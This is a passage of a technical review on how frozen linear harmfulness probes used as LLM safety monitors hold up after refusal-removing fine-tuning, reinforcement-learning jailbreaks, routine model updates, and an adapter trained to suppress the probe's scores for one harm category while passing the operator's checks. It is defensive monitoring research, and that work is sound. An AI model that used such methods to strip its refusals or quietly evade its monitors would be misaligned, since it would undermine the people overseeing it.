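The weakest cells lie outside Llama. Its three runs at a dose of 100 belong to both sets of results, so every cell below 0.892 must come from one of the other five checkpoints. Some of them probably come from layer 28 of Qwen2.5-14B, 60% of the way through its 48 layers. When Lee and colleagues moved the threshold so that the frozen probe flagged about 5% of benign prompts, it classified only 45% to 73% of prompts correctly at that layer. Since two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, it caught between a fifth and three fifths of the harmful ones. The probe also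 did poorly at layer 24 of OLMo-2-7B, with 63% to 70% correct, but reached 96% to 97% at layer 9, so a single "survival" figure for a checkpoint would hide differences between layers.

The 72 cells are also weaker evidence than 72 independent tests would be. They all use prompts from the same dataset, and they come from 18 attacked models in four lineages, with four layers tested in each model. The range from 0.750 to 0.995 gives the lowest and highest values among these cells, not a confidence interval for the next model tested.

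### Why familiar prompts flatter the probe

Lee and colleagues tested the frozen probe on the same 400 prompts they had used to fit it. This favours the probe, although it isn't quite the usual mistake of testing a classifier on its training data, because the model had changed between fitting and testing.

Let hᵢ be the clean model's activation on prompt i, and let δᵢ be the change that fine-tuning makes to it. The frozen probe's new score is

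w·(hᵢ + δᵢ) + b = sᵢ + w·δᵢ

where sᵢ is the old score. Suppose harmful prompt i used to score above harmless prompt j. Their order reverses only if

w·δⱼ − w·δᵢ > sᵢ − sⱼ

To damage the AUROC, fine-tuning must therefore move prompts by different amounts, and the differences must exceed the old gaps.

Logistic regression widens the gaps between harmful and harmless prompts' scores in its training set, partly by fitting chance patterns in those prompts. Suppose it gives a harmful training prompt a score of 4 and a harmless one −4. Fine-tuning would have to move them more than eight points relative to each other to reverse their order. Two new prompts might score 1.5 and −0.5, and their order would reverse after a relative movement of just over two points. The same fine-tuning can therefore keep the training prompts in order while reversing the order of new ones.

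Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on Llama-3.1-8B by removing every prompt that the attack could have trained on. They fitted the probe on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts and tested it on another 200 of each, in three compromised models at four depths. The frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942.

Both ends of this range are about 0.06 lower than for familiar prompts. Some of that gap existed before the attack. On the clean Llama checkpoint, cross-validated probes, each scored only on prompts it wasn't trained on, reached an AUROC of 0.958 to 0.972. Subtracting the post-attack range for unseen prompts from this one suggests that harmful fine-tuning lowers a frozen probe's AUROC on such prompts by between 0.02 and 0.15. The estimate is approximate because the two ranges come from different selections of prompts.

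The probe is still a good classifier at the top of the new range, but at the bottom its AUROC of 0.824 barely beats the 0.813 reached on the same task by a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. With 200 prompts in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.82 is about 0.02, so this difference could easily be chance.

Lee and colleagues tested the probe on separate prompts only for Llama, which had none of the weakest scores. If unfamiliar prompts lowered the other checkpoints' scores by about as much as Llama's, the lowest score would fall from 0.750 to below 0.70. Even on familiar prompts, that score was worse than a word classifier's, which was 0.834 to 0.846 on the original 400 prompts. The evidence that a frozen probe still ranks prompts usefully is therefore good for Llama and for the better layers of the other models, but weak for those models' worst layers.

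### Attacks outside the test

All the attacks in the probe test used the same training objective, imitating a given answer token by token, and the same harmful dataset. The prompts for fitting and testing the probe also came from that dataset. The checkpoints had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues left out Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because the clean model refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench prompts, so there was little refusal behavior for the attack to remove. The exclusion is sensible, but it limits the results to models that started with strong refusals.

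The limit of 100 examples matters because fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples could alter the model far more than the tested attacks did, yet produce about the same refusal rate. In the older experiment by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2 gave the worst-graded answers as often after 50 examples as after 100, so its behaviour had already stopped getting worse, but weights can keep changing after that point. When Lee and colleagues trained LoRA on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B with 100 examples, one pass removed most refusals, but the average size of the weight change more than tripled between the first pass and the eighth.

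Full fine-tuning, which can alter every weight in the layers, also reduced Llama's refusals to zero with 100 examples. However, Lee and colleagues used that attack to test a defence, and their probe results come from LoRA, which confined the update to 16 dimensions per attention matrix. LoRA might disturb the residual stream less than full fine-tuning does, but it might also disturb it more in the few directions it uses, so the probe's performance after full fine-tuning is hard to guess.

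Reinforcement learning can also remove refusals. In GRP-Obliteration (Microsoft, 2026), the model writes several answers to a harmful prompt, and a second model scores them for how directly and fully they carry out the request. Training then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training on a single prompt, with no example answer, can weaken the model's refusals. *Token Buncher* (2025) compares reinforcement learning attacks with supervised harmful fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. Reinforcement learning made the answers more harmful and preserved more of the models' general abilities.

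The harmfulness signal won't necessarily also survive reinforcement learning better. A model needs to understand a dangerous request to answer it well, but it doesn't need to keep that information along the direction the old probe uses. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe, which had nothing to do with harm, lost a good deal of accuracy during reinforcement learning on code. There seem to be no published frozen-probe tests on models that lost their refusals through reinforcement learning or preference training, or on models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

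### Attacks aimed at the probe

Lee and colleagues' attacks removed refusals but were not designed to evade the probe. An attacker who knows the probe can include its scores in the training objective. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They first applied an ordinary instruction-tuning update, then trained a very small LoRA adapter on top. The training pushed the frozen probe's scores down for one category of harmful prompt and held them steady for all other prompts. A further penalty kept the model's outputs close to those it gave after the ordinary update.

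Shire and Kim counted the attack as a success if the probe caught at least ten percentage points fewer prompts in the target category, even after the operator reset the threshold, and the operator's checks detected no problem. One of those checks flags a fall in overall AUROC of 0.05 or more. They ran the attack five times on each of three categories, and it succeeded in three of the five runs on one category and in none on the other two. A check using a separate store of labelled harmful prompts from each category did reveal the successful attacks, but the researchers designed it after seeing the results.

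This attack didn't aim to remove refusals, so it doesn't replicate Lee and colleagues' test, but it does expose a weakness in their measure. AUROC averages over all harmful prompts, so it can stay high when a probe stops detecting one kind but still ranks most of the others correctly. An attack with a narrow harmful dataset, such as one about weapons, might cause this by accident. Lee and colleagues' overall figures can't show whether it happened in their models.

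### The tests compared

The table lists the harmful fine-tuning tests alongside the attack on the probe and two tests of ordinary updates. In the last test, the researchers trained the probe on a pretrained base model and applied it to that model's official successors.

| Source | Model | Change to the model | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA on 5 to 100 harmful examples | Logistic regression at the last token, familiar prompts | AUROC 0.892–0.997 |
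| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful LoRA, three runs | Same method, new prompts | AUROC 0.824–0.942 |
| Lee and colleagues | Six checkpoints, 7 to 14 billion parameters | LoRA on 100 harmful examples | Same method, familiar prompts | AUROC 0.750–0.995 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Open chat models | Fine-tuning to accept harmful instructions | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Harmfulness signal changed little |
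| Shire and Kim | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Small LoRA trained to lower the probe's scores | Logistic regression on averaged tokens | Hidden loss of detection in one of three target categories |
| Duan | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B | Compression and non-harmful fine-tuning | Logistic regression at the last token, new prompts | Median AUROC loss of 0.024 |
| *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | Four model families | Official chat training or distillation | Linear probe fitted on the base model | Similar AUROC after the change |

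Only Lee et al. and Zhao et al. tested models whose refusals had been deliberately trained away. They used different classifiers at different tokens, and both found that much of the signal survives. This agreement makes it less likely that either result depends on a quirk of one method, but the size of the loss is still uncertain.

When a frozen probe loses several hundredths of AUROC on a compromised Llama, the loss is no larger than ordinary fine-tuning can cause. In Duan, which used new prompts throughout, the harmfulness probes started from a median AUROC of about 0.95. None of the training data was harmful, yet AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 36% of the harmfulness cells. That share includes the compressed models, where large drops were rare.

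## Why the probe's threshold fails while its ranking holds

A monitor classifies each prompt by comparing its score with a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure the accuracy of those classifications. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints on 100 harmful examples, the frozen probes' AUROC never fell below 0.750. But at the threshold kept from the clean model, the same probes classified between 50% and 95% of prompts correctly, and at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cells. Half of the prompts were harmful, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have classified 50% correctly.

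### How a shift defeats a fixed threshold

Fine-tuning changes prompt i's score from sᵢ to sᵢ + w·δᵢ, where δᵢ is the change in its activation. If δ̄ is the average change over all prompts, the new score equals

sᵢ + w·δ̄ + w·(δᵢ − δ̄)

The term w·δ̄ is the same for every prompt, so it shifts all the scores equally. This shift can't change their ranking, but it can move many prompts across a fixed threshold. Nothing in the training loss keeps w·δ̄ close to zero.

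Suppose the probe's scores on the clean model are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for benign prompts and mean 3 for harmful ones. The threshold is 1.5, halfway between the means. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* derives the formula. The probe catches Φ(1.5) = 93.3% of harmful prompts and passes 93.3% of benign ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, is 0.933.

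Now let fine-tuning lower every score by 2.

| Scores | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.933 | 0.983 |
| All lower by 2 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 0.02% | 0.654 | 0.983 |
| All lower by 2 | −0.36 (reset) | 91.2% | 5.0% | 0.931 | 0.983 |
| All higher by 2 | 1.5 | 99.98% | 69.1% | 0.654 | 0.983 |

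The harmful prompts now score 1 on average, which is below the threshold, and the probe catches only 31% of them. The operator can correct the threshold using only benign prompts. Their scores now have mean −2, so their 95th percentile is −2 + 1.645 = −0.355, and setting the threshold there restores balanced accuracy to 0.931. An upward shift of the same size lowers balanced accuracy by the same amount, but the monitor then flags most benign prompts.

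Resetting the threshold helps much less when fine-tuning has brought the benign and harmful scores closer together. If the benign mean stays at 0 and the harmful mean drops to 1.5, the AUROC falls to 0.856. At the old threshold of 1.5, the probe catches half the harmful prompts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.717. Moving the threshold to 1.645, the 95th percentile of the benign scores, makes the monitor slightly worse, lowering the share of harmful prompts it catches to 44% and its balanced accuracy to 0.696.

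Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared these two kinds of damage on simulated scores. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. A weaker signal lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, though a fall in AUROC doesn't identify the cause. Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts. A pure shift moves the fitted line up or down and leaves its slope at 1, whereas a weaker signal tends to flatten it. The simulation doesn't show how often real fine-tuning causes either kind of damage.

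### The shift after harmful fine-tuning

For each cell, Lee and colleagues measured how far the scores had moved by dividing the absolute change in mean score between the clean and compromised models by the standard deviation of the clean scores. In the worked example, the standard deviation over both groups together is about 1.8, so a shift of 2 counts as a movement of 1.1. Across the 72 cells, the rank correlation between this movement and accuracy at the fixed threshold was −0.80. The cells are not independent, because they share models and prompts, but a common shift would produce this pattern.

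The measure is absolute, so it doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell. A second test, on Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B-DPO, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, does. It used 200 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, so a probe that labels everything benign has an accuracy of 0.33. Several results were at or near 0.33. At one Tulu layer, all three runs had an accuracy of 0.33, and at one Qwen layer, accuracy ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across runs that differed only in random seed. In the results near 0.33, the scores of almost all harmful prompts had fallen below the threshold.

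An operator could easily miss this failure. The monitor raises no false alarms and hardly any true ones, so its output looks much as it would if users had stopped sending harmful requests.

### Resetting the threshold with benign prompts

Lee and colleagues then changed only the probe's threshold, not its weights. They split the 200 benign prompts in half, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of one half's scores on the compromised model, and tested the probe on the other half and the 200 harmful prompts. This threshold targets a false-positive rate of 5%, and setting it requires no harmful examples.

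Accuracy after the reset ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. Many cells improved a great deal, but on Llama the reset raised accuracy in eight of the twelve cells and lowered it in the other four. It also lowered accuracy at layer 28 of Qwen. The worst reset probes scored below the 0.67 that flagging every prompt would have achieved. Part of the problem is that a 5% false-positive rate isn't the best target for accuracy on such a mixture. A threshold chosen using the test labels scored higher, so the ranking still held information that the benign-only reset didn't use.

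These figures come from the familiar prompts, which give the probe an advantage. In the test on new prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues reset the threshold using a separate set of 100 benign prompts.

| Llama-3.1-8B, new prompts | Threshold from the clean model | Threshold reset on benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean balanced accuracy | 0.602 | 0.713 |
| Range over 12 cells | 0.500–0.848 | 0.595–0.850 |

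The average gain was 0.111 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.130), although the interval at the shallowest layer included zero. The false-positive rate on new benign prompts was between 4% and 9%. Some scatter is unavoidable with only 100 calibration prompts, because the 95th percentile depends on the five or six highest scores.

A balanced accuracy of 0.713 at those false-positive rates means that the probe caught only about half of the harmful prompts. Much of this is due to weaker ranking on new prompts, where the AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.983 in the worked example. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, the means for harmful and benign prompts would be 1.3 standard deviations apart at the lower AUROC and 2.2 at the higher. A threshold that flagged exactly 5% of benign prompts would then catch 37% and 72% of harmful prompts, respectively. Resetting the threshold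 therefore recovers most of the accuracy lost to the shift, but no threshold could make these probes as good as the one in the example.

Resetting the threshold can also lower accuracy when the original threshold still works. As a control, Lee and colleagues reset it on a version of Llama fine-tuned on harmless data, and balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points at all four layers. This is probably because the original threshold still balanced the two kinds of error reasonably well, and moving it to a 5% false-positive rate lowered the detection rate.

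### Thresholds after ordinary updates

Shire and Kim found that thresholds also fail after updates unrelated to attacks. They studied 16 public updates. Six turn a pretrained base model into a chat model, one replaces the base model Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, four replace a chat model with its next version, and five are single stages of chat training. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 update-dataset pairs. The developers didn't make these updates to remove refusals, and chat training usually adds them. The results are therefore evidence of how easily an update can make a threshold fail, but only indirect evidence about harmful fine-tuning.

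For each cell, they trained a logistic regression on the older model's activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of a set of benign prompts scored at or above it. Then they applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model and measured the false-positive rate on other benign prompts.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells, fell by more than half in one, and changed less than that in the other seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, followed the chat training of Mistral-7B v0.1. At a million harmless prompts a day, that rise would add about 140,000 false alarms daily. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that cell, which was its largest change in any cell.

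| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
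| Tulu-3-8B, first to second chat stage | 0.78 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over many random splits of the benign prompts, so Mistral's 17.4 differs a little from 15.12 divided by 1.01.

In all ten cells where false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, because their scores had risen too. The false alarms affect harmless users whose requests sound dangerous. At layer 16 of the same Mistral model, the probe flagged 48% of a standard set of 250 safe but alarming prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process, up from 5%. After the update from Mistral's first chat version to its second, by contrast, benign prompts almost never reached the threshold any more, but the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful ones.

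Eight of the ten large rises came from the nine cells that started from a base model and used the raw prompt. The nine later cells mostly used chat models with their templates, and only three of those thresholds failed. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update, because the input format changed too. The failures also depend on the target false-positive rate. With a 5% target, the rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 cells, though the cells that dropped out of the count had risen by factors of about two or three at the original target.

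Chat training mostly raised the probes' scores, while harmful fine-tuning lowered them in the cells where Lee and colleagues' probes stopped flagging. Training a model to refuse may push prompts towards the harmful side of the probe, and training it to comply may push them away. Shire and Kim's LoRA fine-tunes of the Mistral base model provide some evidence for the first half of this hypothesis. They fine-tuned the model separately on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, which served here as safety training but also supplied the harmful examples in the refusal-removal attack. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate was typically off its target by a factor of about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.6 with Alpaca, averaged geometrically over the layers. At 100 steps the factors were 4.6 and 1.4, so longer training didn't mean a larger error.

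Each of those figures comes from a single training run, and the evidence for the two halves of the guess comes from different models, tokens and probes. A proper test would need to use the same probe on one model fine-tuned in both directions.

The same fine-tunes show that a small part of the change in activations can be enough to make a threshold fail. After 25 steps of safety training, the benign prompts' average activation had moved 51 units, with each entry measured in its own standard deviations. The movement was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine 0.041), but it still included a shift of about 2.1 units along that direction (0.041 × 51). Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the average by 29 units, but only about −0.04 units along the probe's direction (cosine −0.0013). An overall measure of how similar two models' activations are can therefore be high even when the threshold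 fails. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, such a measure was at least 0.993 at every layer, where 1 is a perfect match, but the false-positive rate tripled.

### Shift and spread

A common shift doesn't account for all of these failures. An update can also stretch or squeeze the benign scores around their mean, and at a 1% threshold that matters a good deal, because only the far tail of the distribution reaches it. Shire and Kim therefore modelled the change with two moments, the mean and the standard deviation. If benign scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model maps an old score x to

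x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of the mapped scores that reach the old threshold.

For example, if benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate. At the same threshold, the rate rises to 6.3% if only the mean increases, to 0.8, and to 2.6% if only the standard deviation increases, to 1.2. Together, these two modest changes raise it to 10.2%, about ten times the target.

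Before scoring any of the later updates, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the formula would fit them well. It came within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change in 90.5% of 63 cells, compared with 73.0% for a shift alone. Many of those cells were easy to fit because their false-positive rate had barely changed. Among the 22 cells with larger changes, the full formula was that close in 17, and the shift alone in 9. The formula uses the mean and standard deviation measured after the update, on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it explains the change rather than forecasting it.

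An operator can still turn the idea into a check by running stored benign prompts through the updated model. The operator assumes the scores are roughly normal and estimates the share above the threshold, first from the old mean and spread and then from the new ones. If the new share is at least double or at most half the old one, the threshold needs attention. Across 156 cells at various layers, this check caught 92% of the cells where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. A check on AUROC, built from Duan's criteria for a stale monitor, caught 2%.

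The check could probably also reveal the silent failures that follow harmful fine-tuning, because a large fall in the benign scores would bring the ratio close to zero. But it works only if the operator runs it regularly or knows the weights have changed. Someone who controls an update can also deliberately disrupt a monitor in ways that routine checks miss.

### What a reset needs

Shire and Kim reset the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts, which brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cells of the earlier group. Detection didn't always return to its earlier level. On the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it at the stale threshold, and only 35.1% after the reset. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6% with the same update. AUROC hardly changed in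 either case, so a small loss of ranking accuracy can be concentrated at the high scores where a strict threshold operates.

The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic that the monitor will receive. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one public set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, with no change to the model, because the second set's prompts scored lower. Benign prompts' scores also vary by source, so an operator who resets a threshold on recipe requests and history questions will probably set it too low for a service whose users ask about medicines or computer security.

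Some updates damage the ranking itself, which a new threshold can't repair. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes lost AUROC after model updates. Shire and Kim report that those losses averaged 5.1 to 9.7 percentage points under LoRA, for two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The median loss in Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs was about 0.9 points, and they can't say whether the model, the data or the task explains the difference.

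Bakker and Louizos reduced the loss by changing the probe's input. They run a fixed set of reference prompts through the model and represent each new prompt by the angles between its activation and the reference prompts' activations. The operator reruns the reference prompts after each model update, so part of any change common to all activations may cancel out. The method needs no new labels, and its probes kept their AUROC better than ordinary probes did. The threshold still needs to be checked on the updated model, even if AUROC is good, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts.

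## Benign and routine fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning isn't meant to remove refusals. Companies adapt chat models to their own tasks, and developers turn pretrained base models into chat or reasoning models. If this kind of training damages harmfulness probes about as much as an attack does, the losses Lee and colleagues measured may be a side effect of fine-tuning in general and have little to do with losing refusals. Several relevant studies never checked whether their models still refused, so their results concern how stable probes are under training and are only indirect evidence about models that have stopped refusing.

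### Routine updates to a chat model

Duan fitted probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision. The other seven used LoRA, which adds a set of small trainable matrices, called an adapter, to the model. Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on refusals and other safety behaviour, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The seventh update trained a safety adapter on a model that was already quantized.

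Qwen received all twelve updates and Gemma received nine. With five probes at each of six layers, this gave 630 cells for harmfulness, one for each combination of model, update, layer and probe. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a public dataset with harm labels, and Duan held back 30% of them for testing. On the original models, the probes' median AUROC was 0.946.

| Harmfulness probes | All updates | Fine-tuning only |
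|---|---|---|
| Cells | 630 | 420 |
| Median change in AUROC | −0.024 | about −0.05 or worse |
| Cells that lost 0.05 or more | 36% | 50–54% |
| Cells that ended below 0.70 | 4.3% | 6.4% |

Duan reports the harmfulness figures only for all updates together, but the paper's totals are enough to work out the right-hand column. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 226 of the 630 harmfulness cells. Only 16 quantized cells across all four monitors fell that far, so fine-tuning caused between 210 and 226 of the harmfulness drops. No quantized cell ended below 0.70, so all 27 harmfulness cells that did were fine-tuned. At least half of the fine-tuned cells lost 0.05 or more, so their median loss must have been about 0.05 or more, at least twice the pooled median.

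That typical loss is within the range seen after harmful fine-tuning, when Llama's frozen probes lost roughly 0.02 to 0.15 on new prompts, although the models and prompts differed.

The 420 cells come from only eight training runs, four per model, because merging an adapter made almost no difference to the probes. The percentages therefore depend heavily on what those eight adapters learned. Harmfulness probes deteriorated mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 after privacy training. Repeating the safety training with three random seeds gave similar results, so a single unusual run doesn't explain the decline.

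The choice of prompts mattered too. Duan's "refusal-compliance" monitor is in effect a second harmfulness probe, because its labels record whether a prompt is safe. The prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words and unsafe prompts that reuse those words. The same fine-tuning that damaged the first probe hardly affected this one. Its AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 8% of all cells, and even if fine-tuning caused all of those drops, they would make up only 12% of its fine-tuned cells. Duan takes this as evidence that retraining a behaviour need not spoil the monitor for it, but the labels don't record how the model responded.

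Duan did not measure whether the models refused harmful requests, before or after the updates. The safety adapters probably made refusals more common, if anything.

AUROC also understates the practical damage. Across all updates, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. That estimate is rough because the test set had only about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows just one or two false positives. Probes that read the model's answer lost more than probes that read the prompt, an average of 0.082 against 0.030 in a comparison of 12 cells.

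### Repairing a probe without labels

Refitting the probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, but it requires new labels or at least the old labelled prompts. A refit probe may also learn cues the old one did not use.

Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and the new model, which gives an old activation hᵢ and a new activation h′ᵢ for each prompt. The next step is to fit a map A that brings each Ah′ᵢ close to hᵢ. The old probe then scores a new prompt as

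w·(Ah′) + b

If fine-tuning had rotated every activation by 30 degrees, A would rotate them back. When A is a matrix, the score also equals (Aᵀw)·h′ + b, so the repaired probe is still a linear probe on the new activations. Its weights come from the old probe and the paired activations.

Duan tested this in 216 cells, 54 of them for harmfulness. Half of the harmfulness cells needed repair, and the map brought their AUROC back to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. The criterion for success was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the loss, but these figures show almost complete recovery. Both a random rotation and a map fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

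A linear map can't restore a distinction that the new activations have lost, so its success is good evidence that fine-tuning moved the signal without erasing it. However, the map could be rebuilding the old scores partly from information about the words in the prompt.

The repair requires a copy of the old model, so it suits a company that has updated its own model and kept the earlier weights. Duan did not try it on a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The choice of prompts could matter more for such a model, because a map fitted only on harmless prompts might map harmful ones incorrectly.

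### From base models to chat and reasoning models

Turning a base model into a product changes it far more than adding a small adapter does. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

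The probes were logistic regressions on residual-stream activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos gave every model the prompts without a chat template, so that a base model and its successors received identical tokens. The training prompts came from XSTest, and each test used types of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data. The table gives the AUROC of the frozen base probe and of a probe refitted on the successor.

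| Base model | AUROC on the base | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refit | Distilled: rotation | Chat: frozen | Chat: refit | Chat: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.946–0.948 | 17.1° |

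The frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. These changes are small, but the study is too small to rule out a loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval on XSTest includes losses of up to 0.045.

The rotation column gives the angle between two difference-of-means directions, one from the base model and one from the successor. If harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds of equal spread, with means D standard deviations apart, then the separation along a probe at an angle θ to the line between the means is only D·cos θ. At 35 degrees the cosine is 0.82, so the probe should lose 18% of the separation. For the distilled Llama, where the refit probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, that loss would give an AUROC of about 0.886, slightly below the frozen probe's measured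 0.897.

In all four distilled models, the frozen probe kept more of the separation than expected from the angle of rotation. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions at right angles to w, which don't affect the probe's score. Distillation also rotated 38 other directions by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built these directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

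The frozen probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than refitted ones. Their AUROC still barely changed between the base models and the successors, because the successors' activations separate the prompts better, which roughly offsets the loss. Lee and colleagues saw a similar gain, with every chat checkpoint's AUROC exceeding its base model's by 0.026 to 0.043. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found a parallel in probes that detect whether a statement is true. On the open model OLMo-3, such probes made fewer errors when fitted after chat training than before it, however many labelled examples they had.

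Tsatsos didn't measure refusal in any of these models, and the comparison with chat models involves training that adds refusals, whereas an attack removes them. A probe fitted on the base model can't depend on refusals that later training adds. Its success on the chat model is therefore evidence that the harmfulness signal exists before those refusals and remains after training adds them, but it doesn't show that the signal would remain if an attack removed them.

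Surprisingly, such heavy training damaged the probes less than Duan's small adapters did. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Both studies found small losses on XSTest, and Duan's larger losses for harmfulness were on WildGuardMix.

The choice of token may also matter, since Duan read only the last token of the chat template, while Tsatsos averaged over the end of the prompt itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) offers some support for this, using probes that detect who wrote a text. On the tokens of the text, these probes transferred between base and fully trained models with an average shortfall of at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation, or about 0.02 in AUROC when AUROC is near 0.90. At the last position, where the model begins its answer, even refitted probes did less well after post-training in four of six model families. The study concerns authorship rather than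 harmfulness or refusal, but its results fit the idea that post-training changes the model's representations more at the last position than at the tokens of the request.

### Reasoning data that weakens refusals

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, with no harmful content. They then tested the models' behaviour on 300 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers.

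| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, before → after | 10.0% → 20.3% | 13.3% → 25.3% |
| Accuracy of refit harm-perception probe, before → after | 0.981 → 0.983 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

The harm-perception probe is an ordinary harmfulness probe at the last token. Zhu and colleagues also fitted a safety-decision probe, which predicts from the same activations whether the model will refuse a given harmful prompt. After fine-tuning, the safety-decision probe was no more accurate at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognised harm but no longer acted on it.

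The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. Zhu and colleagues fitted each harm-perception probe from scratch, so it can't show whether the original direction survived. The harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so differences in wording alone could explain an accuracy of 0.98. Fine-tuning had also removed only some of the models' refusals. By the paper's measurements, the fine-tuned models still avoided harmful answers to 75% to 80% of the prompts, although Zhu and colleagues write in the introduction that the refusal rate fell to the level of chance.

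The original 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 prompts, so always guessing "refuse" was right 91% of the time. The safety-decision probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, with an accuracy of 0.923 against 0.917, a difference of about two prompts. A drop from there back to the baseline is too small to call a collapse, although the probe may have done better at deeper layers.

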